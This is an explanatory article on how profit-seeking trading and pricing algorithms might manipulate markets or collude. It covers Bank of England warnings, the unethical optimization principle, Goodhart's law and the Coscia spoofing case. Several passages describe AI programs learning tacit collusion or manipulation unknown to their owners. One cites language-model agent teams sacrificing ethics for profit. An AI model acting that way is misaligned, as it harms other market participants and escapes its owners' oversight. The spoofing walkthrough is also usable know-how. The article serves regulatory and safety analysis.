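# Manipulation and collusion by profit-seeking trading and pricing algorithms

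## What manipulation and collusion are, and why profit-seeking algorithms raise concern

Banks, funds and specialist trading firms use computer programs to trade shares, bonds and other financial contracts. Shops, landlords and petrol stations use other programs to set their prices. Most of these programs have the sole aim of earning their owner as much money as possible. Manipulating a market or colluding with competitors can be lucrative, at the expense of everyone else in the market. Regulators and economists therefore worry that a program instructed only to maximise profit will end up doing one or the other, perhaps without its owner knowing.

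### Order books, trading algorithms and pricing algorithms

Most modern exchanges run on an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. For a single share it might look like this:

| Offer | Number of shares | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 300 | £10.03 |
| Sell | 200 | £10.02 |
| Buy | 250 | £10.00 |
| Buy | 400 | £9.99 |

Someone who wants 400 shares at once takes the 200 on offer at £10.02 and then another 200 at £10.03. The cheapest remaining offer is now £10.03, so the purchase has raised the price. Traders also use the order book to predict where the price will go. A long queue of offers to buy suggests that the price is about to rise, even though the buyers can usually cancel those offers any time before someone accepts them.

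A trading algorithm is a program that makes some or all of the decisions about what to buy or sell, when, at what price and in what quantity, and sends the orders. Jonathan Hall's *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) distinguishes two trading styles that such a program might follow. (Hall is a former trader and an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the financial system as a whole for the Bank of England.) A value trader looks for a gap between an asset's price and what the asset is worth. A flow-analysis trader tries to predict what other traders are about to do. High-frequency programs, which trade in fractions of a second, already use flow analysis over short periods. Some analyse the order book, and some submit small orders and observe the response. Others trade against a large institution's persistent order, then quickly unwind and take a position on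 the same side as the institution. Hall described these as methods of prediction, not abuses. But a program that models how others respond to an order is close to one that places orders to provoke that response.

A pricing algorithm has the simpler job of setting the price at which a firm sells its own goods. It uses whatever data its owner supplies, such as costs, stock, the time of day and rivals' prices. For example, a petrol station's algorithm might cut the price of petrol a few minutes after the station across the road does.

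### Manipulation and two kinds of collusion

Market manipulation means trading or placing orders to create an artificial price or a false impression of supply and demand. A trader can do this alone, for example by placing large buy orders that she plans to cancel, waiting for others to mistake them for real demand, and then selling at the higher price.

Collusion requires at least two parties. Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs each of them £6, and 100 customers a week buy from whichever is cheaper, splitting evenly if the prices match. Each shop can charge £10 or £9. If both charge £10, each sells 50 items and earns £200 a week. If only one drops to £9, it sells all 100 items and earns £300, and the other earns nothing. If both drop to £9, each earns £150. In any single week, a shop earns more by charging £9 whatever the other does, but both earn less when they both charge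 £9 than when they both charge £10.

The shopkeepers could avoid undercutting each other by meeting and agreeing to stay at £10. This is explicit collusion, an agreement between competitors to restrain competition. They could also keep the price at £10 without communicating. If each can see the other's price and expects the other to respond to a price cut with a cut of their own, undercutting gains £100 once and then loses £50 every week after that. This is tacit collusion, in which competitors hold prices or profits above the competitive level without any agreement because each expects the others to react if it competes harder. Economists call such prices and profits supra-competitive.

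Shops can sustain the £10 price without communicating if they value future profits enough. If δ is the value today of a pound earned next week, staying at £10 for good is worth 200/(1 − δ), while undercutting now and earning £150 a week afterwards is worth 300 + 150δ/(1 − δ). Staying at £10 is at least as good whenever δ is two-thirds or more, a condition that shops repricing weekly can easily meet. But this calculation assumes that the rival notices the cut and responds to it every week afterwards. If the rival cannot see the cut, or forgives it after a week, undercutting becomes profitable. Software that constantly checks competitors' prices and responds within minutes removes much of that uncertainty, which is one reason economists became interested in pricing algorithms.

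### Objectives and reinforcement learning

A program's objective is the quantity that people build or train it to optimise, which need not be profit. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes models that predict a security's price. Their objective is to minimise the error between the predicted and actual price, usually measured as the average squared error, and other rules turn their forecasts into trades. When a program's objective is trading profit, every action that affects profit counts towards that objective, including actions that work by moving the price.

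Reinforcement learning is a method by which a program learns through trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward, with its objective built up from those rewards. If one of the two shopkeepers hands her pricing to such a program, it at first tries both prices more or less at random and keeps a running estimate of what each one earns. A week at £9 against a rival at £10 brings in £300, so the estimate for £9 rises and the program charges £9 more often. Once the rival cuts too, weeks at £9 bring in only £150. A program that also takes account of last week's prices, and of profits in later weeks, could in principle settle on £10 for as long as the rival does the same. It could do this without being told to collude and without any code about agreements or competitors' interests. Only experiments and market data can show whether real programs get that far.

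It therefore matters who chose the conduct. Designed conduct is misconduct that people wrote into a program, which carries it out faster than they could by hand. Shared conduct arises when competitors use common software whose recommendations or rules keep them from competing as they otherwise would. Learned conduct develops as a program optimizes for its objective, without anyone having specified it. Intent is easiest to prove when someone ordered the misconduct to be coded, and hardest when the program learned it.

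Language-model agents complicate the last category. Such an agent is a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, that uses a set of tools to pursue a given goal over many steps. It may never have traded before, but its training text includes a great deal about how people make money in markets, honestly and dishonestly, so it can use a manipulative strategy without discovering it by trial and error.

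### The concern as officials have put it

In May 2024, Hall examined the problem in what he called an extended thought experiment. He began with the general point that an optimising program pursues whatever measure its reward function contains. If that measure only stands in for what people want, the program can pursue it without giving them what they want. He gave the example of a program that was trained to maximise its score in a computer game and circles endlessly to collect bonus points. (The unethical optimization principle, due to Beale and co-authors, expresses a related concern mathematically.) In financial markets, the measure is return, which traders seek for themselves, while the public needs them to provide a stable, efficient market.

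The mismatch usually does little harm and may even be useful. A value trader who buys an underpriced share for her own gain pushes its price up towards what it is worth, which benefits everyone who relies on that price. Trading on flow analysis can have the opposite effect. If an asset is already underpriced but more selling is coming, the profitable move is to sell, which drives the price further from fair value.

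Hall then imagined handing each style to a deep neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from many layers of numerical weights tuned in training rather than rules a person can read. He named the value trader Val and the flow trader Flo. His worry about Val, which doesn't depend on any misconduct, was that firms would converge on the same best model, leaving a market that is efficient in good times but brittle under a shock. He compared this with 1998, when the hedge fund LTCM almost completely collapsed.

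Flo is the one relevant to manipulation and collusion. Hall supposed that it trains in a market alongside other learning programs. When the same parties meet repeatedly, the most profitable strategy is often to cooperate until someone else stops, as with the two shops. Flo and programs like it would therefore tend to collude, and Hall stressed that this would not be because they are immoral. Flo might also learn that it profits from sudden swings in supply and demand, and then learn to make such swings larger or more likely. That tendency could stay hidden on ordinary days and appear only during a shock.

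The argument depends heavily on how Flo was trained. Recorded prices do not react to a program's orders, so a program that learned only from past data could not discover that its orders move the market, or that it could profit from moving it. To learn this, it needs practice in a live market or in a simulation that responds to its orders. A profit objective is not enough by itself, and Hall did not claim that it was. He also said that he was describing possible future systems "rather than anything I am seeing in the market today".

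Hall acknowledged that human traders face the same temptations. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK markets, addresses these through rules on market abuse. Hall suggested that firms train their programs on the rule book too. They would then have to test whether a program had learned to value compliance or only to avoid getting caught. He also wanted kill switches and held that the human manager remains responsible.

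In April 2025 the Bank of England's full Financial Policy Committee took up both of Hall's fears about Flo. It warned that more autonomous trading models might learn that periods of market stress increase their chances of profit, and so act to make stress more likely. Such models might also facilitate "collusion or other forms of market manipulation", and do so "without the human manager's intention or awareness". The Committee said managers might be unaware because some models keep learning from other programs around them, and because people find it hard to explain why a model produced a given output. These warnings assume that firms give the models more autonomy, and the Committee cited no actual case. Its wording also treats collusion as a form of manipulation, but the two are better kept apart because collusion, even when unspoken, requires more than one trader, while a single trader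 can create a false price.

That October, Hall told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets for the time being, according to a report by Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The Bank's attention had moved to agents by the following June, when its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden (2026), discussed AI and financial stability in *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers at Sintra. She warned that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drifted from the original goals or from those of public policy, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. She also said, according to the same article, that investors were mostly using AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that the use of agents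 could rise rapidly.

According to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Hall said in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, meaning the supply of traders ready to buy and sell when others need to. He had listed similar risks in 2024.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) followed two weeks later. In its summary, the Committee noted that AI agents had grown more sophisticated since July, and that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control both single agents and interacting groups. It related these developments to cyber and operational risk. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Committee was also concerned that agents at different institutions could respond to similar information at once,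 speeding up movements of deposits and investments even if every system worked as intended. The Bank is studying agents as portfolio managers in simulated markets through Project Logos, with the Bank for International Settlements.

Much of this official writing, then, is about herding. Many programs selling at the same moment can do great damage without manipulation or collusion, so evidence that AI makes markets more volatile would not show that it increases either.

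### How far firms let AI trade on its own

Automated trading is old, and most trading programs do not learn once they are live. The Bank's 2025 study found that trading firms and systematic hedge funds use AI largely to predict prices. Any neural networks they use mostly sit inside rules-based systems with a human in the loop. Firms were experimenting with strategies that need minimal human involvement, but good training data is scarce in many markets, and an unconstrained network could take positions that risk managers neither expect nor understand. A year earlier, Hall had heard that firms use deep learning to look for trading signals, then put those signals into more predictable programs. He also cited a survey by the Dutch regulator AFM, in which proprietary traders relied mainly on simple regression models, though most thought reinforcement learning was promising.

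The Bank of England and the FCA published a newer survey in October 2026, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. The detailed results come from 105 full responses and describe only the firms that took part, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Among those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Business Quarter reports that 46% had more autonomous agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to do things such as execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

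The largest financial firms also appear not to let AI decide trades by itself. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 of a *Financial Times* report of 13 November, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the institutions with this policy.

These figures are self-reported, and the 2% represents only about two of 105 firms. It isn't comparable with the 2% in the Bank's 2024 survey, which counted fully autonomous uses of AI rather than firms. A count of firms also gives little idea of how much trading is at stake, because AI use is concentrated. The top ten respondents in 2026 accounted for 62% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material to their business, so a policy change at one or two of them could matter more than the same change at fifty smaller firms.

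## The argument that return-seeking optimisers tend to pick unethical strategies

Hall's worry about Flo depends on how one imagined program trains. Nicholas Beale, founder of the firm Sciteb, and three academics, Heather Battey, Anthony Davison and Robert MacKay, made a more general, quantitative argument in *An unethical optimization principle* (2020). Beale had presented early versions of the idea at the Bank of England and elsewhere in spring 2019. The four claimed that a program that maximises risk-adjusted return (return marked down for the risk taken to earn it) will pick an unethical strategy more often than the share of such strategies available would suggest, unless its objective takes enough account of the possible penalties for unethical conduct.

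The program only has to score many strategies and keep the one with the highest score. It does not have to learn, understand markets or model its rivals.

### What the program's score leaves out

Suppose an insurer has a program choose a rule for turning a driver's details into a premium. Each possible rule is a strategy, s, and the program scores it by its apparent return, A(s). Some rules carry a cost that the score omits. If customers, regulators or courts later find out what the firm did, they may fine it, sue it or take their business elsewhere. Beale and colleagues write C(s) for that cost, adjusted for risk, and define the true return as

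T(s) = A(s) − C(s) + Q(s)

where Q(s) covers every other way in which the forecast turns out wrong. They call a strategy "red", or unethical, if C is above zero, and "green" if C is zero. Their example is a newspaper report from early 2018 that several British motor insurers quoted appreciably more for a fictitious driver named Mohammed Smith than for a John Smith with identical details. A pricing rule with that effect could have a high A and still lose the insurer money once C arrived. For a trading program, A would include the profit from orders placed to mislead other traders, and C would include the fine.

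The program's choice depends only on A, so it is affected by any difference in A between red and green strategies. The authors assume that returns net of penalties, A − C, have the same distribution in both groups. Suppose strategies of either kind earn £100,000 on average after penalties, and the red ones attract penalties averaging £20,000. The red strategies then have an average apparent return of £120,000, compared with £100,000 for the green ones. The authors write Δ for this advantage in the mean. They also argue that because penalties vary from one red strategy to another, red returns will usually be more spread out, with a standard deviation 1 + γ times that of green returns.

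### The unethical odds ratio

Let η be the share of available strategies that are red, and pU the probability that the top-scoring strategy is red. The unethical odds ratio, written Υ (capital upsilon), is how many times the optimiser raises the odds of an unethical choice, compared with choosing a strategy at random:

Υ = pU/(1 − pU) ÷ η/(1 − η)

If 5% of the available strategies are unethical, a random choice has odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053, of being unethical. An odds ratio of 10 raises those odds to 0.53, which gives the program a probability of about 0.35 of picking an unethical strategy. If a firm cuts the unethical share to 1%, the same ratio still gives a probability of about 0.09, or one in eleven.

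### Why the best of many draws depends on the tail

A small advantage in average returns can become a large one among the highest-scoring strategies. Suppose that green returns follow a normal distribution and red returns follow the same distribution shifted up by half a standard deviation (Δ = 0.5, γ = 0). A red strategy is then 1.9 times as likely as a green one to score more than one standard deviation above the green average, 4.6 times as likely to score more than three above, and 12 times as likely to score more than five above. As the program compares more strategies, the winning score tends to rise, and the red advantage at that score rises with it. Because this advantage grows without limit, pU tends to one as the number of strategies grows, however small η is.

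With a fat-tailed distribution, by contrast, comparing more strategies raises the winning score without continuing to raise the odds that the winner is red. In a Pareto distribution, the chance of a return above x is x^(−ν), where a smaller ν (here called the tail index) means a fatter tail. If red returns are 1 + γ times as spread out, their chance of exceeding x is ((1 + γ)/x)^ν. The ratio of the two chances is (1 + γ)^ν, which doesn't depend on x, so a red strategy has the same relative advantage however high the winning score is. A shift of Δ stops mattering, because adding 0.5 to a return is trivial when the winning score is in the thousands.

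Beale and colleagues derived these results from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. The best of n draws is roughly bₙ + aₙX, where bₙ is its typical level, aₙ measures how much luck moves it, and X is a random variable with a known distribution. For normal returns, aₙ shrinks as n grows, so any fixed advantage eventually outweighs luck. For Pareto returns, aₙ grows in proportion to n^(1/ν), so luck eventually outweighs Δ. The limits of Υ are as follows.

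| Distribution of returns | Red has a higher mean only | Red has a wider spread only |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | no limit (pU tends to one) | no limit (pU tends to one) |
| Exponential, with mean 1 | e^Δ | no limit (pU tends to one) |
| Log-normal | 1 | no limit (pU tends to one) |
| Pareto or Student t | 1 | (1 + γ)^ν |

The exponential and log-normal limits in the middle column do not appear in the paper, but both follow from its formulas. These limits also qualify the abstract's summary that pU tends to one unless returns are fat-tailed. Exponential returns are not fat-tailed, yet a mean advantage of 0.5 raises the odds by a factor of only 1.65, no matter how many strategies the program tries.

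In the fat-tailed case, a tail index of 7 and a spread 50% wider for unethical strategies give an odds ratio of 1.5^7, or about 17. If 5% of strategies are unethical, the program then picks one about 47% of the time. With a spread only 5% wider, the ratio is 1.4. Fatter tails also lower the ratio. With a tail index of 3 and the same 50% extra spread, it is 3.4. When enormous returns are fairly common among ethical strategies too, an unethical one needs more than a modest edge to have the highest return.

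### How many strategies it takes

A limit is a poor guide to what happens when a program compares ten thousand strategies, so Beale and colleagues simulated that case 10,000 times for each setting, with 10% of the strategies red. They drew returns from a normal distribution and from two versions of the Student t distribution, which is bell-shaped but has fatter tails the fewer "degrees of freedom" it has. The probability that the best strategy was red was as follows.

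| Distribution of returns | Δ = 0.5 | γ = 0.2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 41.4% | 54.0% | 86.8% |
| Student t, 12 degrees of freedom | 20.4% | 33.7% | 50.1% |
| Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | 11.8% | 17.9% | 20.7% |

A random choice would be red 10% of the time, so the optimiser amplifies the risk in every cell, but barely in the bottom left one. (For γ = 0.2 and 4 degrees of freedom, the limiting formula gives 18.7%, close to the simulated 17.9%. The authors print about 15%, which looks like a slip.)

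With a smaller red share and no extra spread, the thin-tailed limit can be extremely slow to arrive. Beale and colleagues give an exact integral for pU with m red and n green strategies:

pU = m ∫ Fⁿ(Δ + (1 + γ)x) f(x) F^(m−1)(x) dx

Here f is the density of green returns and F(x) is the probability that a green return is below x. The integral adds up, over every possible score, the probability that the best red strategy has that score and every green one falls below it. It reproduces the simulated 41.4%. The following figures are not in the paper, but come from evaluating its integral numerically for normal returns with η = 0.01, Δ = 0.5 and γ = 0. The probability of a red winner is about 6% with ten thousand strategies, 9% with a million and 24% with a trillion. It reaches one half only at around 10^20 strategies, so the result that it tends to one is true but of little practical use here.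 Still, the 9% probability with a million strategies is nine times the base rate.

The chance that the optimiser picks a red strategy rises much faster with the number of strategies when red returns are more spread out. With η kept at 0.01, replacing the half-standard-deviation shift with a 20% wider spread raises that chance from 9% to about 27% at a million strategies. Whether red returns are in fact more spread out is therefore one of the most important questions about the model.

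### Assumptions behind the result

"An unethical optimization principle" says that red returns have the wider spread under "mild conditions" on how penalties relate to net returns. The conditions look less mild when written in terms of A, the apparent return available to the program. For A to vary more among red strategies than green ones, the covariance of A and the penalty C has to exceed half the variance of C. Roughly, each extra pound of penalty must go with more than 50p of extra apparent return. That is plausible where fines scale with the gains from wrongdoing. But if the size of the penalty is unrelated to the apparent return, the assumption of equal net returns implies that red strategies are less spread out than green ones. In the limit, the principle would then reverse, and a green strategy would almost always win.

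The reversal could require searching a very large number of strategies, though. With a mean advantage of 0.5 and a spread 5% narrower, red strategies remain over-represented among high scores up to ten standard deviations above the green average. A program sampling normally distributed returns would need more than 10^23 strategies to reach that level. In practice, then, a slightly narrower spread doesn't cancel the effect of a mean advantage. But the conclusion still depends on facts about penalties that somebody would have to measure.

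The assumption of equal net returns describes which strategies happen to be available. It does not imply that raising fines makes misconduct more attractive, even though Δ equals the average penalty in the formula. If a regulator doubled every fine, A would stay the same, so the program would make the same choice and its owner would lose more. Higher penalties change what the program does only if someone builds them into its objective or removes the strategies they apply to.

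The calculation assumes that returns are independent, but the returns of strategies in a real search are not. A thousand versions of a rule that buys after prices rise, each waiting a slightly different number of seconds, will mostly earn similar returns. Beale and colleagues showed how one might count the independent strategies. They joined 1,001 random normal values with straight lines and took ten readings per interval, about 10,000 in all. Extreme values more than an interval or two apart were practically independent, so the readings counted as between roughly 500 and 1,000 separate strategies. In the paper's preprint, Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019) had suggested that the difference between 10^6 and 10^26 strategies may not matter once the limit is known. That may hold for fat tails, but in the normal example above, the probability of a red winner rises from 9% with 10^6 strategies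 to about two-thirds with 10^26.

Correlation also makes it hard to say what η is. If nearly all the red strategies are variants of one spoofing scheme, ten thousand of them may give the optimiser only a few independent chances to pick a red one, and counting them separately would overstate the risk.

Real programs also rarely choose by drawing strategies at random. Reinforcement learning, for instance, improves a program's behaviour step by step from its starting point. Such a search can reach scores that random sampling would need 10^20 attempts to match, which makes the slow limit less reassuring than it looks. But it can also settle on a reasonably profitable honest strategy and never reach the dishonest ones, especially if the strategies in between lose money. The formula accounts for neither possibility, and judging which is more likely would require knowing what lies between the program's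 starting point and the misconduct.

A strategy counts as "unethical" here only if stakeholders might penalise it, which is narrower than the word's ordinary meaning. If several shops' pricing programs keep prices high through tacit collusion, and nobody would ever fine or boycott the shops for it, the strategy is green, however much customers overpay. So is manipulation that nobody could detect. T likewise measures the owner's return, not what is good for everyone else in the market. A program whose objective included C perfectly would still manipulate prices whenever the profit exceeded the expected penalty. The principle is therefore better read as a warning to owners that their programs will run up costs they have not counted, and heeding it protects ethics only as far as the penalties reflect ethics.

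### Thin tails, fat tails and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Several authors have tried to make the law precise, and they seem at first to disagree with Beale and colleagues about which tails are dangerous.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, wrote a measure M as the true goal G plus an error ξ, and asked what happens to G as someone selects for ever higher M. When the goal and error are independent and normal, the harm is slight, because the correlation between M and G among the top values of M fades extremely slowly. When the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal, this correlation can turn negative, so that pushing M higher makes G worse. Their rule of thumb for heavy tails is that even with a correlation of 0.99 between M and G, selecting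 more tightly than the top 14% can already backfire. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, similarly found that harder selection can raise true value without limit when errors are light-tailed and independent, but that with sufficiently heavy-tailed errors the selected options end up no better on average than unselected ones.

Fat tails therefore make the problem worse under Goodhart's law but milder under the unethical optimization principle. This is because Beale and colleagues study how often the winning strategy is unethical, while the Goodhart results concern how good the winner is. Suppose returns are normal and the winner is an unethical strategy that scores seven standard deviations above average, with a penalty worth half a standard deviation. The program has broken the rules, but its owner still comes out six and a half standard deviations ahead. Misconduct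 can therefore be both frequent and profitable when tails are thin.

The two approaches agree on the worst case, in which penalties are fat-tailed and net returns are not. The strategies with the highest apparent returns are then mostly those with the largest hidden penalties. Beale and colleagues note in their appendix that when red returns have the fatter tail, the probability that a red strategy has the highest return tends to one. Their milder fat-tailed result assumes that red and green tails are equally fat. They also cite a *Financial Times* tally of $276 billion in penalties on Western banks, spread over 11 types of misconduct. The second-largest type, the mis-selling of payment protection insurance, cost $62 billion, so the top two made up at least about 45% of the total. Such concentrated penalties are consistent with a fat tail, but a tally by type of misconduct does not show how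 penalties vary between strategies.

The Goodhart results above mostly assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is false here because a penalty depends on what the strategy does. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, dropped that assumption. If goal and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, and the goal varies more than the error, then selecting for a high measure still raises the goal, by about (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) for each unit of the measure. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, an owner keeps about 80p of each extra pound of apparent return. They also built an example with a power-law error tied to the goal, in which selection drives the goal to zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. The shape of the tail is therefore not enough on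 its own to predict how much harm an optimiser will do.

### Related evidence

Beale and colleagues tested their formulas on simulated returns, not on the strategies of a working trading or pricing program. The principle has since received more praise than testing. *Ethics and AI*, an article from EPFL, Davison's university, quotes the computer scientist Wendy Hall calling the work "a really important paper" because it shows that an ethically neutral objective does not make a system act ethically. The mathematics supports her point if unethical strategies have the advantage that Beale and colleagues assume.

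The mathematics isn't specific to AI either. A bank that gives more capital each year to its best-earning traders, without asking how they made their money, selects among people in the same way that an optimiser selects among strategies. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* treats competition in society more generally as an optimiser that pursues a proxy and runs into the same kinds of problems as AI systems. Beale and colleagues point out that the bank penalties tallied above came too early for AI to have played a part. The difference with software is that one owner can compare more strategies.

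An experiment with language models comes closer to testing the argument. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compares single agents with teams of agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, on consultancy tasks such as cutting a regional hospital's costs or raising profit on loans. Each proposal was scored separately for business goals and ethics. The teams sacrificed ethics for business results more than the single agents did. When the task was to build a recommendation system, prompts could steer single agents towards unethical solutions too, and single agents and teams scored about the same.

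The principle would predict that pattern if teams consider more options and keep the most profitable one. But the pattern could just as well arise because each agent in a team sees only part of the job and none objects. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would need to know how many proposals each side considered and what share of them were unethical.

### Using the principle to find bad strategies

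If unethical strategies are concentrated at the top of the ranking, compliance officers should look there. Beale and colleagues suggest drawing a large sample of strategies, ranking them by apparent return and having people inspect the best k. In their simulations, 200 strategies chosen at random from the 10,000 would include about 20 red ones. With normally distributed returns, the top 200 contained about 51 red strategies when Δ was 0.5, and about 77 when γ was also 0.2. With fat-tailed returns (4 degrees of freedom) and both advantages, the top 200 contained about 46, more than twice as many as random inspection would find.

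The paper also proposes using the inspection to estimate η, the share of bad strategies overall. If a fraction p of the top k are red, the estimate is p/((1 − p)Υ + p). With p = 0.3 and Υ = 10, this gives about 4%. The paper calls the estimate rough, and its simulations suggest the error can be large. The formula uses Υ, which describes the single best strategy, but p comes from the top 200, where the advantage of red strategies is weaker. With normal returns and Δ = 0.5, Υ is about 6.4 and the average p is 25.7%, which gives an estimated red share of about 5% when the true share is 10%. Adding γ = 0.2 lowers the estimate to about 1%, a tenth of the true share.

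The paper tests whether red strategies have an advantage by fitting a curve to the highest returns of each group and checking whether the two curves differ. The test detected the difference in about 90% of samples for normal returns with both advantages, but in only about 5% with 4 degrees of freedom, which is how often it would give a false alarm if there were no difference. In that case, an officer who inspects the top of the list will still find more bad strategies, but won't be able to tell why from the statistics.

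Removing red (unethical) strategies by inspection depends on people being able to recognise them. That may be feasible for an insurance rule that uses a customer's name, but it is harder for a trading program, because placing and cancelling orders is normal and the misconduct may lie in what the orders are for. If officers remove nine in ten red strategies and run the optimiser again, the odds of it picking a red one fall roughly tenfold, but any it does pick will be one they failed to recognise.

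Beale and colleagues would prefer to deal with the problem earlier, by adjusting the objective to reflect how ethical each strategy is or by having the program reject unethical outcomes as it learns. Either change requires someone to specify the misconduct in advance, well enough for a program to measure it, whereas the inspection method only requires people to recognise misconduct when they see it. Beale has since also discussed panels as a safeguard, according to Z/Yen's page for a podcast interview, *Nicholas Beale On The Importance Of Responsible AI*.

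## Spoofing programs written to order: Michael Coscia and Navinder Sarao

Michael Coscia, a commodities trader from New Jersey, and Navinder Sarao, a futures trader from west London, commissioned software to place orders they did not want anyone to accept. Their cases are the best evidence of manipulation by design, because the court records show what each man asked his programmer for and how the code worked.

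### How spoofing works

Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand. Coscia and Sarao did it with futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Suppose each contract covers 1,000 barrels of oil, and a trader wants to sell five contracts at a good price. He adds three orders to the book:

| Offer | Price | Other traders' contracts | His contracts |
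|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | $80.03 | 20 | |
| Sell | $80.02 | | 5 (genuine) |
| Buy | $80.01 | | 60 (false) |
| Buy | $80.00 | 20 | 60 (false) |
| Buy | $79.99 | 30 | |

Before he arrived, the book held orders to buy 50 contracts and sell 20. It now holds orders to buy 170 and sell 25. Other traders see only the total at each price, so they can't tell that most of the demand comes from a man who is also selling. A program that uses flow analysis predicts that the price will rise and buys the cheapest contracts on offer, which are his five at $80.02.

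He cancels the 120 false contracts and does the same thing in reverse, with a genuine order to buy five at $80.01 and large false orders to sell just above it. Other programs now predict a fall, and one of them sells to him. He makes one cent a barrel on 5,000 barrels, or $50. A computer can do all this in under a second.

A spoofer risks someone accepting his false orders. A single large seller could leave him holding 60 unwanted contracts, about $4.8 million of oil. A spoofing program therefore needs rules for withdrawing the large orders before they trade, and those rules can later become evidence against its owner.

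The US Congress outlawed spoofing by name in July 2010, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The offence depends on the trader's intent when placing the order, so someone who places an order in good faith and then changes her mind has not spoofed. Prosecutors do not have to show that the price moved.

### The programs Coscia commissioned

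Coscia was the sole owner of Panther Energy Trading. In 2011 he had a programmer, Jeremiah Park, build two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Kenneth Ripple, 2017), the federal appeals court opinion that upheld Coscia's conviction, gives the fullest account of them. Park testified that Coscia wanted the programs to act like a "decoy" and to "pump" the market. Park understood this to mean that Coscia wanted other traders' algorithms to react.

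In one round of copper trading, Coscia's software offered five contracts for sale at 32755 (about $3.28 a pound), slightly above the market. It then placed large orders to buy at 32740, 32745 and 32750, each one step closer to the small order. Someone bought the five contracts. The software next placed an order to buy five at 32750, along with orders to sell 184 contracts at 32770 and then 32765. Someone sold him the five, and the software cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. A copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so the profit was about $62.50 before fees.

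The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually some milliseconds, or when another trader accepted part of a large order, or when the small order had traded in full. The time limit can be innocent, because market makers, who make money by continually offering both to buy and to sell, also withdraw prices that are a few milliseconds out of date. Cancelling after a partial trade is harder to explain, because someone who wants 50 contracts should usually be glad to get the first three. A cautious trader might still take those three as a sign that the price is about to fall. Coscia made a similar argument to the jury, saying that cancelling the large orders was common sense because it reduced his risk. But when regulators had asked him earlier why the small orders lacked the same protection, he answered only that the program had been written that way.

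The software ran for about ten weeks from August 2011. It placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned Coscia $1.4 million, almost all of it in tiny amounts. He netted only $1,070 on the six transactions behind the spoofing charges, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Among the trading firms on the other side, Citadel lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, according to its witness, and the founder of XTX Markets estimated his firm's loss at "low hundreds of thousands of dollars". Some traders left the market while the spoofing went on.

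### Cancellation rates as evidence of intent

Coscia's main defence was that his orders were real. Anyone could have accepted them while they were open, and other traders did so thousands of times. His lawyers added that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing concrete distinguished his intentions from theirs.

The total number of cancellations could not settle the matter. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) had found that Coscia's software cancelled more than 98% of its large orders, as the law firm Cadwalader reported, and that is close to the figure his lawyers gave for the whole industry. What set him apart was the difference between his own large and small orders. The trial record that Ripple summarised gives these shares:

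| Exchange | Small orders that traded | Large orders that traded |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Intercontinental Exchange | about 52% | 0.5% |

A compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders normally place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. He had found nobody else in the period who cancelled large orders at a completely different rate from small ones. Coscia's average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade, while the ratio for other traders ranged from 0.9 to 2.6. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of the large orders from other high-frequency traders. This last comparison is the best answer to the 98% argument, because it compares Coscia with the group he claimed to resemble.

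Ripple replied that Coscia could not complain that the law might catch honest traders when his own conduct fell squarely within it. He added that the law does not catch honest traders, because it applies only to people who intend to cancel an order when they place it. A "fill-or-kill" order, for example, disappears if nobody accepts it at once, but the trader who places it hopes that someone will. Coscia's lawyers objected that this only distinguishes intending to trade under some conditions from intending to cancel under some conditions. Ripple answered that Coscia had meant to cancel the large orders under all conditions, and that the few that traded made no difference.

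That reply is convincing only because of the other evidence the jury heard. A program that cancels an order when a condition is met does not by itself show whether its owner hoped the condition would be met. The rates in the table, the rule about partial trades and Park's account of his instructions together make the innocent reading very hard to believe. Ripple wrote that no single piece of evidence necessarily establishes spoofing. He also distinguished an earlier case in which a court had refused to infer, merely because traders cancelled some orders, that they never meant those orders to trade.

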